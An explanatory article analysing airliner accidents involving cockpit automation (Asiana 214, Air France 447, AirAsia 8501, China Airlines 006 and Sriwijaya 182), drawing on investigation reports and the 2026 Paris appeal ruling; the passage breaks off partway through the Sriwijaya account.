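The runway's glide slope transmitter was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent visually. Four lights beside the runway show two white and two red when the aircraft is on the right path, more white when it is too high, and more red when it is too low. Every 777 approach he had flown in service had used an electronic glide slope. When investigators asked whether he had been worried about doing without one, he said he had been "very concerned" (Claims Journal, *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle*,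 2013).

The approach started to go wrong well before the autothrottle was involved. About 14 miles out, a controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the airport. The autopilot was in flight level change, a mode that uses the elevators to hold the selected speed. When the trainee selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the rate of descent fell to about 300 feet a minute. He switched to vertical speed mode and selected a descent of 1,000 feet a minute, which was too slow even to stay on the proper path.

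By 8.5 miles out, the pilots were 900 feet too high. "This seems a little high," the instructor said. The trainee increased the descent to 1,500 feet a minute, but less than half a minute later, while still several hundred feet high, he returned it to 1,000. He could have seen the error by comparing his height with a normal path, which loses about 300 feet per mile. He could also have lowered the flaps further or extended the speedbrakes to descend steeply without speeding up.

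At five miles they were still 400 feet too high and flying at 174 knots. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later tried to stabilise the approach from this point in a simulator, but could not do so by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana's rules allowed. They succeeded consistently when they started at the same speed but at the correct height.

### How the autothrottle stopped holding the speed

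By then the trainee had followed normal practice and set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. Then, apparently hoping to descend faster, he selected flight level change again. He did not announce it, and later remembered thinking about pressing the button but not whether he had pressed it. The instructor was busy with the flaps and missed the change.

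In flight level change mode, the autothrottle sets thrust to take the aircraft towards the selected altitude. That altitude was now above the aircraft, so the nose began to rise and the thrust levers moved forward. The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down again.

He had put the autothrottle into HOLD mode by overriding the levers. In this mode, the autothrottle removes power from the motors that move the levers and doesn't control thrust or speed. The mode display showed the word HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

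Albright reproduces much of the NTSB's second-by-second account of what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | The trainee selects flight level change, and a climb begins |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | The trainee disconnects the autopilot |
| 77 | About 1,400 | About 167 | The levers reach idle, and the autothrottle goes into HOLD |
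| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed is on target, but the engines are at idle |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four runway lights are red |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution chime sounds |
| 7 | Below 100 | Below 114 | The instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The stick shaker is operating |

The 777's autothrottle leaves HOLD mode if the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors are off. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on, but this crew switched off only the trainee's. If both had been off even briefly, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and held 137 knots.

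The aircraft also had a protection that pilots call wake-up. If the autothrottle is armed but disengaged and the speed gets too low, it engages by itself and adds thrust. It did not do this in HOLD. In an article published by Informa Markets, Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the NTSB's board, noted how odd it was that pilots had this protection with the autothrottle disengaged but lost it when the autothrottle was nominally still engaged. The trainee had been astonished when an instructor demonstrated wake-up in the simulator, and he assumed that it was always available, much like the low-speed protection on the A320.

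At 500 feet the approach was unstable, and Asiana's rules required a go-around. The aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, and its speed was falling, with the engines turning at 24 per cent instead of about 56 per cent. The approach still looked nearly right because the speed at that moment was 137 knots, as planned, and the lights showed the aircraft only slightly high. The crew continued, as crews do in about 97 per cent of unstable approaches, according to industry figures that the NTSB cited.

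Within seconds the aircraft sank below the proper path. The trainee thought he would fail the training flight if all four lights turned red, so he raised the nose. The engines stayed at idle, and the higher nose made the aircraft slow down faster. On the A320, or on a 777 with its autothrottle in speed mode, thrust would have increased automatically.

The instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24. When the instructor said "it's low", the trainee thought he meant the height and pulled back further. The trainee had not trimmed the aircraft since disconnecting the autopilot. Bramble explained that the trainee was therefore already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the proper approach speed, so he was less likely to feel the extra few pounds needed as the speed fell. The trainee may have brought this habit from the A320, which pilots do not normally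 trim by hand.

The caution chime sounded 11 seconds before impact. A go-around begun at that moment would probably have cleared the seawall, but the instructor did not push the thrust levers forward until about four seconds later, and jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle. He called for a go-around two seconds before the landing gear hit the wall.

### What the NTSB blamed

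The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, did not monitor the airspeed adequately and delayed the go-around. One contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Others included the crew's poor communication, the trainee's lack of preparation for visual approaches, weak supervision and fatigue.

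Asiana's policy was to make full use of the automation. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, described pilots who usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Sumwalt adds that nearly a fifth of the airline's 777 landings were automatic, and that a simulator instructor had called manual flying a "big scare for everybody". The NTSB thought that if the trainee had flown the 777 by hand more often in training, he would most likely have trimmed it properly, seen the speed falling and added power. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to allow more manual flight in training and in service.

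This claim is plausible but hard to test. It fits Ebbatson's finding that recent hand flying particularly affects control of airspeed. But the trainee believed the autothrottle was managing the speed, so a pilot with excellent manual skills might also have failed to watch it. The NTSB listed expectation and reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring, along with workload and fatigue.

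### Weak flying or poor design?

Boeing put the responsibility on the crew. Its chief engineer for flight decks told a hearing in December 2013 that no flight parameters were more critical than glide path and airspeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. A former Boeing chief pilot added that automation was there to help pilots, not to replace them.

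Events early in the approach support this view. The crew were 900 feet too high before the trainee made his fatal choice of mode. They had ordinary ways to correct their height but did not use them in time, and they continued below 500 feet with the engines at idle. Albright, who trains business-jet pilots, doubts that reliance on automation was the main problem. He blames poor visual flying, deference between the pilots and a weak understanding of the equipment. He also infers that the trainee cannot have had a hand on the thrust levers during the approach, because he would have felt that they were at idle. The levers of a 777 do move with the autothrottle, so they offered a clue besides the mode display.

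Bramble described a confusion of roles that could arise on any training flight, in which the trainee was deferential, the instructor began doing parts of the trainee's job, and each thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around. Albright also attributes the crew's deference to Korean airline culture, but such a broad explanation isn't needed to account for the recording.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had good reason to expect the autothrottle to maintain it, according to KQED. The airline told the NTSB that inconsistencies in the 777's logic had disabled its low-speed protection, and that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover, AIN (2014) reported. The NTSB largely agreed about the alert, which Boeing had designed to prevent stalls in cruise, where crews have altitude to spare and more time for the engines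 to respond.

The best evidence for the design explanation is that some 777 instructors also misunderstood the autothrottle. The NTSB asked four Asiana instructors what it would do after roughly this sequence of actions. Two correctly said it would go into HOLD. One did not know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 learned that HOLD gave no low-speed protection only when Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

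Pilots outside Asiana also misunderstood the automation. Claims Journal reported that the same behaviour had surprised an FAA pilot on a Boeing 787 in 2010, and KQED reported that US and European regulators had both warned Boeing about it. Before the board met, Sumwalt asked the head of 777 training at a large US airline how well pilots had understood the exception, and was told not well at all. Four years after the crash, he asked a United Airlines captain about it in the cockpit of a 777, and the captain answered incorrectly.

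Accounts differ on what the trainee had been taught. Sumwalt says that even his ground instructor did not understand the exception. But Roger Cox, who led part of the investigation with Bramble, told the same safety conference that a ground instructor had warned a group of students, including the trainee, about the exception and called it an anomaly. If the trainee heard this warning, he did not retain it. He told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the automation and needed to study more.

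Both weak visual flying and confusion about the autothrottle are needed to explain this crash. The confusion doesn't account for the first ten miles of the approach or the decision to continue at 500 feet, and weak flying doesn't explain why an experienced captain believed an engaged autothrottle would keep the aircraft at a safe speed. Better flying would probably have prevented the crash, because a crew on the proper path would have had no reason to select flight level change. But wake-up still would not have worked in HOLD, and another tired crew with the same mistaken belief could have encountered the same problem. The NTSB estimated that if wake-up had worked in HOLD, it would have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

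Sumwalt wanted the board to recommend that Boeing redesign the wake-up logic, but he lost the vote 3–1. The board instead made a broader recommendation that Boeing develop and evaluate ways to keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*.

Boeing later changed the 777's software so that the autothrottle would activate automatically in HOLD. The new version had its own fault, which FlightGlobal described in 2022. When a pilot started a go-around with the autothrottle at idle and pushed the levers forward, the autothrottle pulled them back to idle instead of disconnecting, which left the aircraft short of speed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) required US airlines to install a corrected version within three years.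 The FAA had never made the earlier update mandatory, so this was also its first order to require the protection that Flight 214 lacked.

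## What happens when the automation suddenly returns control to the pilots?

At Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco, the crews misunderstood automation that was still running. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and both pilots at the controls knew at once that they had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people aboard.

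Search teams took nearly two years to find the wreckage, under 3,900 metres of water. Using the recovered flight recorders, France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Ice in the speed probes

The captain, who was 58 and had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving his two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32, had 2,936 hours and was acting as the captain's relief. The pilot monitoring was 37 and had 6,547 hours, more than two-thirds of them on this type of aircraft. They were in cloud at 35,000 feet, at night, and expected some turbulence, so the pilot flying had phoned the cabin crew to warn them.

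An A330 works out its airspeed from three pitot probes, which are small tubes facing into the airflow. A probe measures the total pressure of the air that rams into it, and separate sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. At low speeds, the difference between them is roughly

p_t − p_s ≈ ½ρV²

where p_t is the total pressure, p_s the static pressure, ρ the density of the air and V the airspeed. The formula needs a correction at cruising speed, but the principle is the same. Heaters and drain holes normally keep the tubes clear. If ice crystals enter faster than the heater can melt them, they pile up inside, the measured total pressure drops towards the static pressure, and the computed speed collapses. The blockage usually clears by itself in a minute or two.

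In an example from the BEA, the airspeed indicator of an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 should read 272 knots, but with ice in the probes it might read 97. The indicated altitude would also drop by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure. A pilot who saw that drop would have a reason to raise the nose, although the aircraft had not descended.

The computers reject one bad airspeed reading by comparing it with the other two. On Flight 447, two of the three readings fell within about a second of each other. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law, which removed stall protection. When the third reading fell a few seconds later, the autothrottle disconnected and the flight director's guidance bars disappeared.

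### The climb and the fall

The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." A gust was rolling the aircraft to the right, and he moved his stick to the left and back. In normal law, moving the stick sideways sets a rate of roll, but in this version of alternate law it moves the control surfaces on the wings directly. He therefore had to correct the roll with controls that had just begun to respond differently. He moved the stick rapidly, almost from one stop to the other. Over ten seconds, the nose rose from its cruising attitude of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees.

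The pilot did not need to climb. When the investigators simulated the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled but its pitch and height hardly changed.

The pilot monitoring called out that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. He read out some of the alert messages in no clear order. He noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, which slowed the climb but didn't stop it.

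An aircraft loses a lot of speed when it climbs at this height. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, its true airspeed is about 461 knots, which gives it enough kinetic energy to climb about 9,400 feet (V²/2g). Climbing 3,000 feet with thrust just matching drag would use about a third of that energy and slow the aircraft to about 380 knots. The airspeed indicator reads much lower than the true airspeed in thin air, and it would fall from 272 knots to a little over 200. Flight 447 climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed was down to 185 knots near the top.

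At 2:10:49, though, the pilots had not yet lost control of the aircraft. The roll was under control, the nose was a little above 6 degrees, the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees, and the left-hand speed display had been correct for 13 seconds. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers fully forward and pulled the nose up.

Within seconds the airframe was shaking. The A330 trims itself, so as the pilot kept commanding nose-up, its horizontal stabiliser moved from 3 degrees to 13 in about a minute and stayed there. At 2:11:37 the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took over with his own stick. The pilot flying took control back almost immediately without saying so.

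The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was more than 40 degrees. For about half a minute the pilot flying held the stick back and fully to the left. He then pushed it forward for a time, and the angle of attack fell but never went below 35 degrees. Near 10,000 feet both copilots were moving their sticks at once. In the last second of the recording, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at almost the same speed, with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

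### What the crew could see and hear

Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a chirping noise, and at one point it sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The crew had several reasons to doubt the warning or miss its meaning.

On the A330, the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning depends on the Mach number. At Mach 0.8 the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle, so in alternate law turbulence can set off the warning. It sounded twice in the first ten seconds of the emergency, for less than a second each time. It should have lasted longer, but ice had lowered all three measured Mach values, and at a low Mach number the threshold rises to about 10 degrees. Such brief warnings would have seemed like false alarms.

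The second, better-known flaw in the logic is that the warning can switch off during a stall. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch the warning off. This prevents false alarms on a slow-moving aircraft. In Flight 447's stall, the air met the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, although the ice had gone. The warning stopped just as the captain entered the cockpit. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning came back.

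| Time | What the crew saw or heard | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:14 | Two stall warnings, each under a second | Flying normally apart from the roll and the rising nose |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Guidance bars set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute | Climbing and losing speed |
| 2:10:51 to about 2:11:45 | Continuous stall warning, with guidance bars set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute for most of the time | Entering the stall and starting to fall |
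| From about 2:11:45 | Speeds invalid and no stall warning | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| From about 2:12:17 | Stall warning returns as the nose goes down | Still stalled, at a smaller angle of attack |

The guidance bars came back because nobody had switched off the flight director. Whenever two airspeed readings agreed again, the bars reappeared in vertical speed mode, with the aircraft's current climb rate as the target. A pilot who kept them centred would have held the aircraft in a climb it could not sustain. The recorders cannot show whether the pilot flying was following them. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed starts with turning off the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle, which would have removed the bars.

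No instrument showed the angle of attack. With the wings level, it is

angle of attack = pitch + angle of descent

so an aircraft with its nose 15 degrees up that is descending at 25 degrees meets the air at 40. The crew could see the pitch, which looked like a climb, and the altimeter, which was unwinding fast. To recognise the stall they had to put the two together while they distrusted their instruments.

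The speed displays may also have misled the pilots. An arrow on the display predicts the airspeed ten seconds ahead. When the right-hand probe cleared, at about the time the stall warning began, the measured speed jumped and the arrow probably showed a strong acceleration. The BEA notes that pilots learn to regard flying too fast as a serious danger, although modern wings and controls have reduced that danger. By 2:12:02 the thrust levers were at idle, which is hard to explain as a response to a stall but would make sense if the pilot flying thought they were going too fast.

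Finally, the two sidesticks on an A330 are not linked. With linked control columns, a pilot who pulls back moves the other pilot's column too. Here the pilot monitoring could see the aircraft climbing but could not feel the other pilot pulling back, and the captain, behind them, had no large column to look at.

The stall warning's design explains much of the later confusion but less of the original mistake. As the aircraft entered the stall, the warning worked as intended for nearly a minute, and the pilot flying pulled back throughout. He also pulled back on two later occasions as the warning returned, so he had not simply learned to avoid triggering it.

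### How other crews coped with the same failure

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases, from five airlines, in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and stall warnings sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and every crew eventually got the autopilot back. The crews generally kept within about a thousand feet of their altitude unless they chose to descend, as five did after a stall warning.

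Nothing in the recordings or the pilots' accounts suggests that any of these crews carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure either, even its first steps, which pilots are supposed to memorise. None of them set the 5 degrees of pitch it calls for. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. Seven turned the autopilot back on during the event, two of them while it was using two speeds that matched but were both wrong.

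Pilots' statements from 17 events, two of which were among the 13, show a similar pattern. The crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them and they often thought it inconsistent with everything else. Some received so many alerts that they struggled to choose a procedure. The crew of Flight 447 were therefore fairly typical in failing to identify the fault and distrusting the warning, but exceptional in climbing 3,000 feet and continuing to pull up.

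The case closest to theirs occurred in November 2003, when at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far back as the stick would go, and the nose eventually rose to 13 degrees. They flew so roughly that at times everyone aboard would have been lifted against their seat belts. But they pushed the nose firmly down whenever the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

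Together these sources cover 29 events in which the crew kept control. Adding Flight 447 gives one loss of control in 30 sudden takeovers in these conditions, or about 3 per cent. The true rate was probably lower, because investigators did not have usable records of every event. The figure is still one of the few estimates from real flights of how often a manual takeover fails.

### What the pilots had practised

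All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, the pilot flying in February 2009. But the BEA found that neither copilot had trained at high altitude for either the procedure or flying by hand. They had practised stalls in courses on the A320, where they learned to recognise an approaching stall and felt the shaking that comes before it.

Only the captain had relevant training. He had practised stalls at 33,000 feet when he qualified on the A300 in 1990, and his A320 course in 1997 had included an exercise that combined unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. Air France's own A320 courses in 1998, 2001 and 2004 did not include the airspeed exercise. The captain was in the rest compartment when his training was needed, and he returned to a situation he had probably never seen in a simulator.

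Air France had also made the procedure harder to start by splitting Airbus's single procedure in two. Crews were to carry out the first part from memory if the safety of the flight was in danger, and otherwise to begin with a written checklist. Some pilots in the earlier events had seen no need for the procedure because they considered the speeds plainly wrong, not "unreliable". The airline's rules also required the captain to call for an emergency manoeuvre. With the captain gone, that presumably fell to his relief, who was already busy flying the aircraft.

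Startle is the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, which can make people freeze or overreact and leave them confused for some time afterwards. The BEA concluded that it played a major part in the Flight 447 copilots' loss of the flight path and their failure to understand what was happening. Its human factors group, which included pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist, set out what a crew needs in order to respond well to a surprise. The signs must be strong enough to pull pilots away from what they are doing, and quick to identify. Pilots must have rehearsed the first actions so well that they can take them without diagnosing the problem, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different action. Flight 447's crew had a strong signal, but the other conditions were missing.

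The group also cited research in which people under a heavy workload failed to take in alarms, especially when the sound conflicted with what they could see. That could explain why the pilots said nothing about a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody can now ask the pilots whether they heard the warning and dismissed it or never took it in.

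### AirAsia 8501

Five and a half years later, another crew lost control of an Airbus in much the same way, but without ice in the probes. Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014, crashed into the Karimata Strait, killing all 162 people aboard. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) gives the Indonesian investigators' account.

It began with a minor fault in the system that limits how far the rudder can move. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rudder problem cited in air crash* (2015) reported that the system had a cracked solder joint and had failed 23 times in the previous year, including nine times in December. During the flight it set off four cautions in 14 and a half minutes (AIN, 2015), at 6:01, 6:09, 6:13 and 6:15 in the morning (The Jakarta Post, 2015). The aircraft could have flown on safely with the fault.

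Three days earlier, the captain had seen an engineer clear the same fault on the ground by resetting the circuit breakers of the flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder limiter. After the fourth caution, someone in the cockpit reset the breakers in the air. One of the two breakers is behind the first officer's seat, and The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation* notes that the captain would have had to leave his seat to reach it. FLYING's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* describes the reset as outside the recommended procedures.

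Cutting power to the computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and put the flight controls into alternate law. The rudder moved slightly and the aircraft began to roll to the left. The first officer, who was flying, didn't touch his stick for nine seconds, and by then the bank was 54 degrees. He rolled the wings back towards level, but he also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed rapidly from 32,000 feet to more than 38,000 and stalled.

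The captain told the first officer several times to "pull down", a contradictory instruction because pulling the stick raises the nose. The captain pushed his own stick forward while the first officer held his back, mostly as far as it would go. The computers add the two inputs unless one pilot presses a button to take priority, and neither pilot took over cleanly. The aircraft came down nearly level, with an angle of attack of about 40 degrees. The report described the stall as "beyond the capability of the crew to recover", as quoted by The National.

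This crew had valid airspeeds, and their stall warning kept sounding until the end of the recording. This kind of accident can therefore happen without the lost airspeeds and silenced stall warning of Flight 447. On both flights, the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in alternate law at high altitude, and the aircraft rolled unexpectedly. One pilot pulled back and kept pulling, while the other knew that something was wrong but could not feel what the first was doing.

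### Lost skill, missing training, startle or design?

Both accidents can look like proof that airline pilots have forgotten how to fly, and there is some evidence for this in Flight 447. The pilot flying had made seven landings in three months, about as many as the less accurate long-haul pilots in the studies by Haslbeck and colleagues, and like them he made large stick movements.

But he had the roll under control after about 40 seconds, and the aircraft was still flying normally when the stall warning started. He lost the aircraft through his response to the warning, and responding correctly depends on recognising the situation and knowing what to do. The TAM crew flew just as crudely, perhaps more so, but pushed the nose down when the warning sounded. In Casner's simulator test with false airspeeds, 14 of 16 pilots did the same.

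The evidence also fits a lack of training better than a loss of skill, because simulator sessions concentrated on take-offs, landings and engine failures. If a pilot has never hand-flown an A330 at 35,000 feet in alternate law, more hand-flown approaches at lower altitude might improve his instrument scan and handling, but they would not teach him how close he is to a stall at cruising altitude. Automation was still partly responsible, because this training seemed unnecessary when the autopilot almost always worked at that altitude and the aircraft normally could not stall.

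Startle helps to explain the first few seconds, when one pilot overreacted and the AirAsia first officer did nothing. It explains the following minutes less convincingly, because the other crews who lost their airspeed readings must have been startled too, and they coped. Perhaps startle determines how badly a takeover begins, and the pilots' ability to recover depends on their training.

The cockpit design can't be the whole explanation, because the crews who survived the same failure had the same displays, sticks and warnings. But a design that most crews survive can still be a poor one. The investigators found that most of those crews did not understand the failure well enough to use the right procedure, which suggests that they got by because the blockage was short and they left the controls more or less alone. Flight 447's crew did not leave the controls alone, and from then on nearly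 every peculiarity of the cockpit made recovery harder. A clear message that the airspeeds were unreliable would have helped in the first few seconds, and an angle-of-attack display might have helped for three minutes longer.

### The court case

French judges have spent years considering whether mistakes by Airbus and Air France caused the deaths in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, or whether the pilots' actions did. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial opened in 2022. In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies because, although they had been imprudent, it saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, as reported in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

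The prosecution appealed, and after a two-month hearing the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the verdict on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The judges held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The faults are listed in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus had four:

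- It did not provide a general alert message explaining the cause of the failure, although there had already been incidents in which all three probes iced up.
- It did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court's experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, which is where it was when the captain came back.
- It classed the loss of airspeed as "major" instead of "hazardous", and this kept the European regulator from ordering corrective action.
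- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice crystals.

Air France had not trained its pilots properly for the situation, and had not made proper use of reports from crews who had encountered the problem in 2008 and 2009. The judges found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. They rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain.

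The message about the cause of the failure is the most persuasive of these points because it addresses exactly the difficulty that the earlier crews reported. The stall procedure is more doubtful, because pilots have to recognise a stall before they can use the procedure, and this crew gave no sign that they had. The regulator, EASA, also had a part in the decision about classification. AVweb quotes the accident report as saying that EASA had confirmed how serious the failure was and still chose not to make new probes mandatory. Air France had begun to change them on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

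The earlier incidents could support either side's case. They showed that a competent crew could survive the failure with the existing displays and training, which makes the pilots' actions look decisive. But they were also repeated warnings that crews were not using the procedure the companies relied on. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling and said the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error. The judges went further than the BEA's safety investigators, who listed the crew's inputs and failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the BEA does not assign blame and the court was deciding whether two companies were criminally liable.

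Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus noted in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and said it would ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, to review the legal questions. According to Airways, that court examines how judges applied the law and does not rehear the facts. It will therefore not settle what the pilots would have done with a better warning or better training.

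## What happens when the automation hides a growing problem?

The crew of Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, but an autopilot can keep working while a fault gets worse. The aircraft then flies almost normally for as long as the autopilot can correct for the fault. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that operators notice the trend only when it is beyond their control.

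Automation hid a growing problem on a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985 and a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 in 2021. In both cases the engines on one side were producing more thrust than those on the other, and the autopilot compensated until it ran out of roll control.

### How the correction runs out

Uneven thrust swings the nose towards the weaker side. The wing on the stronger side then meets the air faster and produces more lift, so the aircraft also rolls towards the weaker side. Pilots normally stop the swing with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could not use the rudder, only the ailerons and the spoilers, which are panels that rise from the top of a wing to reduce its lift. The pilots' control wheels turned as the autopilot moved these surfaces.

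The wheel angle needed to balance the thrust is roughly

δ ≈ k × ΔT/V²

where ΔT is the difference in thrust between the two sides, V is the airspeed and k depends on the aircraft. The controls lose force as the aircraft slows, so a drop from 250 to 225 knots means about 23 per cent more wheel for the same thrust difference.

An autopilot can turn the control wheel only so far to counter a roll. Until it reaches that limit, the wings stay where the pilots expect them, whether the autopilot is using a tenth of its roll control or nearly all of it. When the aircraft needs more correction than the autopilot can apply, it starts to roll even though the full correction is still applied. If a pilot then disconnects the autopilot, that correction is lost and the aircraft rolls faster.

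In memo ANM-99-01, the FAA described a similar process in which the autopilot disengages by itself and the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. The FAA acknowledged that its certification standards and guidance did not cover this in any detail.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people aboard. Turbulence made its speed vary, and the automation reduced the thrust of all four engines, then increased it. The outer right-hand engine did not respond. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traced this to a worn fuel control and the air the engine was supplying to the air conditioning. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out.

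The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days. Those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued. This time the captain left the autopilot on while the flight engineer tried to restart the engine, although the aircraft was 11,000 feet above the maximum altitude for a restart. The autopilot was still holding 41,000 feet, above the aircraft's three-engine long-range cruising altitude of 37,000 feet, and the speed fell.

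| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 250 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | About 235 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 230 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 225 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 | 20° left, then returning to centre | 64° right |

The captain's training manual said to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, which would have taken the load off the autopilot. The flight recorder shows he did not use the rudder before losing control. He was concentrating on the airspeed. At about 10:14:30 he released the altitude hold and used the autopilot to lower the nose, and 20 seconds later he disconnected the autopilot to lower it faster. He knew the aircraft was banking right, but apparently not how steeply.

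The 747 rolled onto its back and dived into cloud with its nose 68 degrees below the horizon. Ten seconds after the autopilot was disconnected, the control wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, the same direction the aircraft had been rolling. The NTSB thought the captain's inputs had probably made things worse. The pilots saw their attitude indicators spin and believed the instruments had failed, but investigators found no evidence of a failure. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. It had fallen nearly 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and lost large parts of its tailplane. Two people were seriously injured.

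The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and said the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would probably have noticed that he had to keep turning the wheel further to the left.

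Masking by the automation explains the first three minutes better than the last one. The bank to the right began at about 10:13:58, and for the next 52 seconds it was visible on the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator the pilot was watching. The NTSB considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taipei and the flight had lasted almost ten hours, but found that the evidence did not support it as an explanation. Still, a tired pilot might well fixate on one instrument in this way.

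### Sriwijaya Air 182

Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, took off from Jakarta for Pontianak on 9 January 2021 and crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes, killing all 62 people aboard. The captain had nearly 18,000 flying hours, about half of them on the 737. KNKT's 2022 final report, which AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height* (2022) reproduces at length, begins its account with a thrust lever that did not move.

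As the aircraft climbed through about 7,800 feet, the autopilot and autothrottle changed modes for a gentler climb, which needed less thrust. The right-hand lever stayed at climb power because of friction or binding in its mechanical linkage. The autothrottle compensated by moving the left-hand lever back further, which kept the speed close to its target but made the thrust increasingly uneven. The autopilot had to correct for this imbalance while turning the aircraft right to avoid bad weather.

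| Time | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:38:40 | About 20° right | The left lever starts moving back from 47.5°, while the right lever stays at about 46° |
| 14:39:19 | 15° right | The left lever reaches 35° |
| 14:39:40 | 15° right | The control wheel is 19° to the right |
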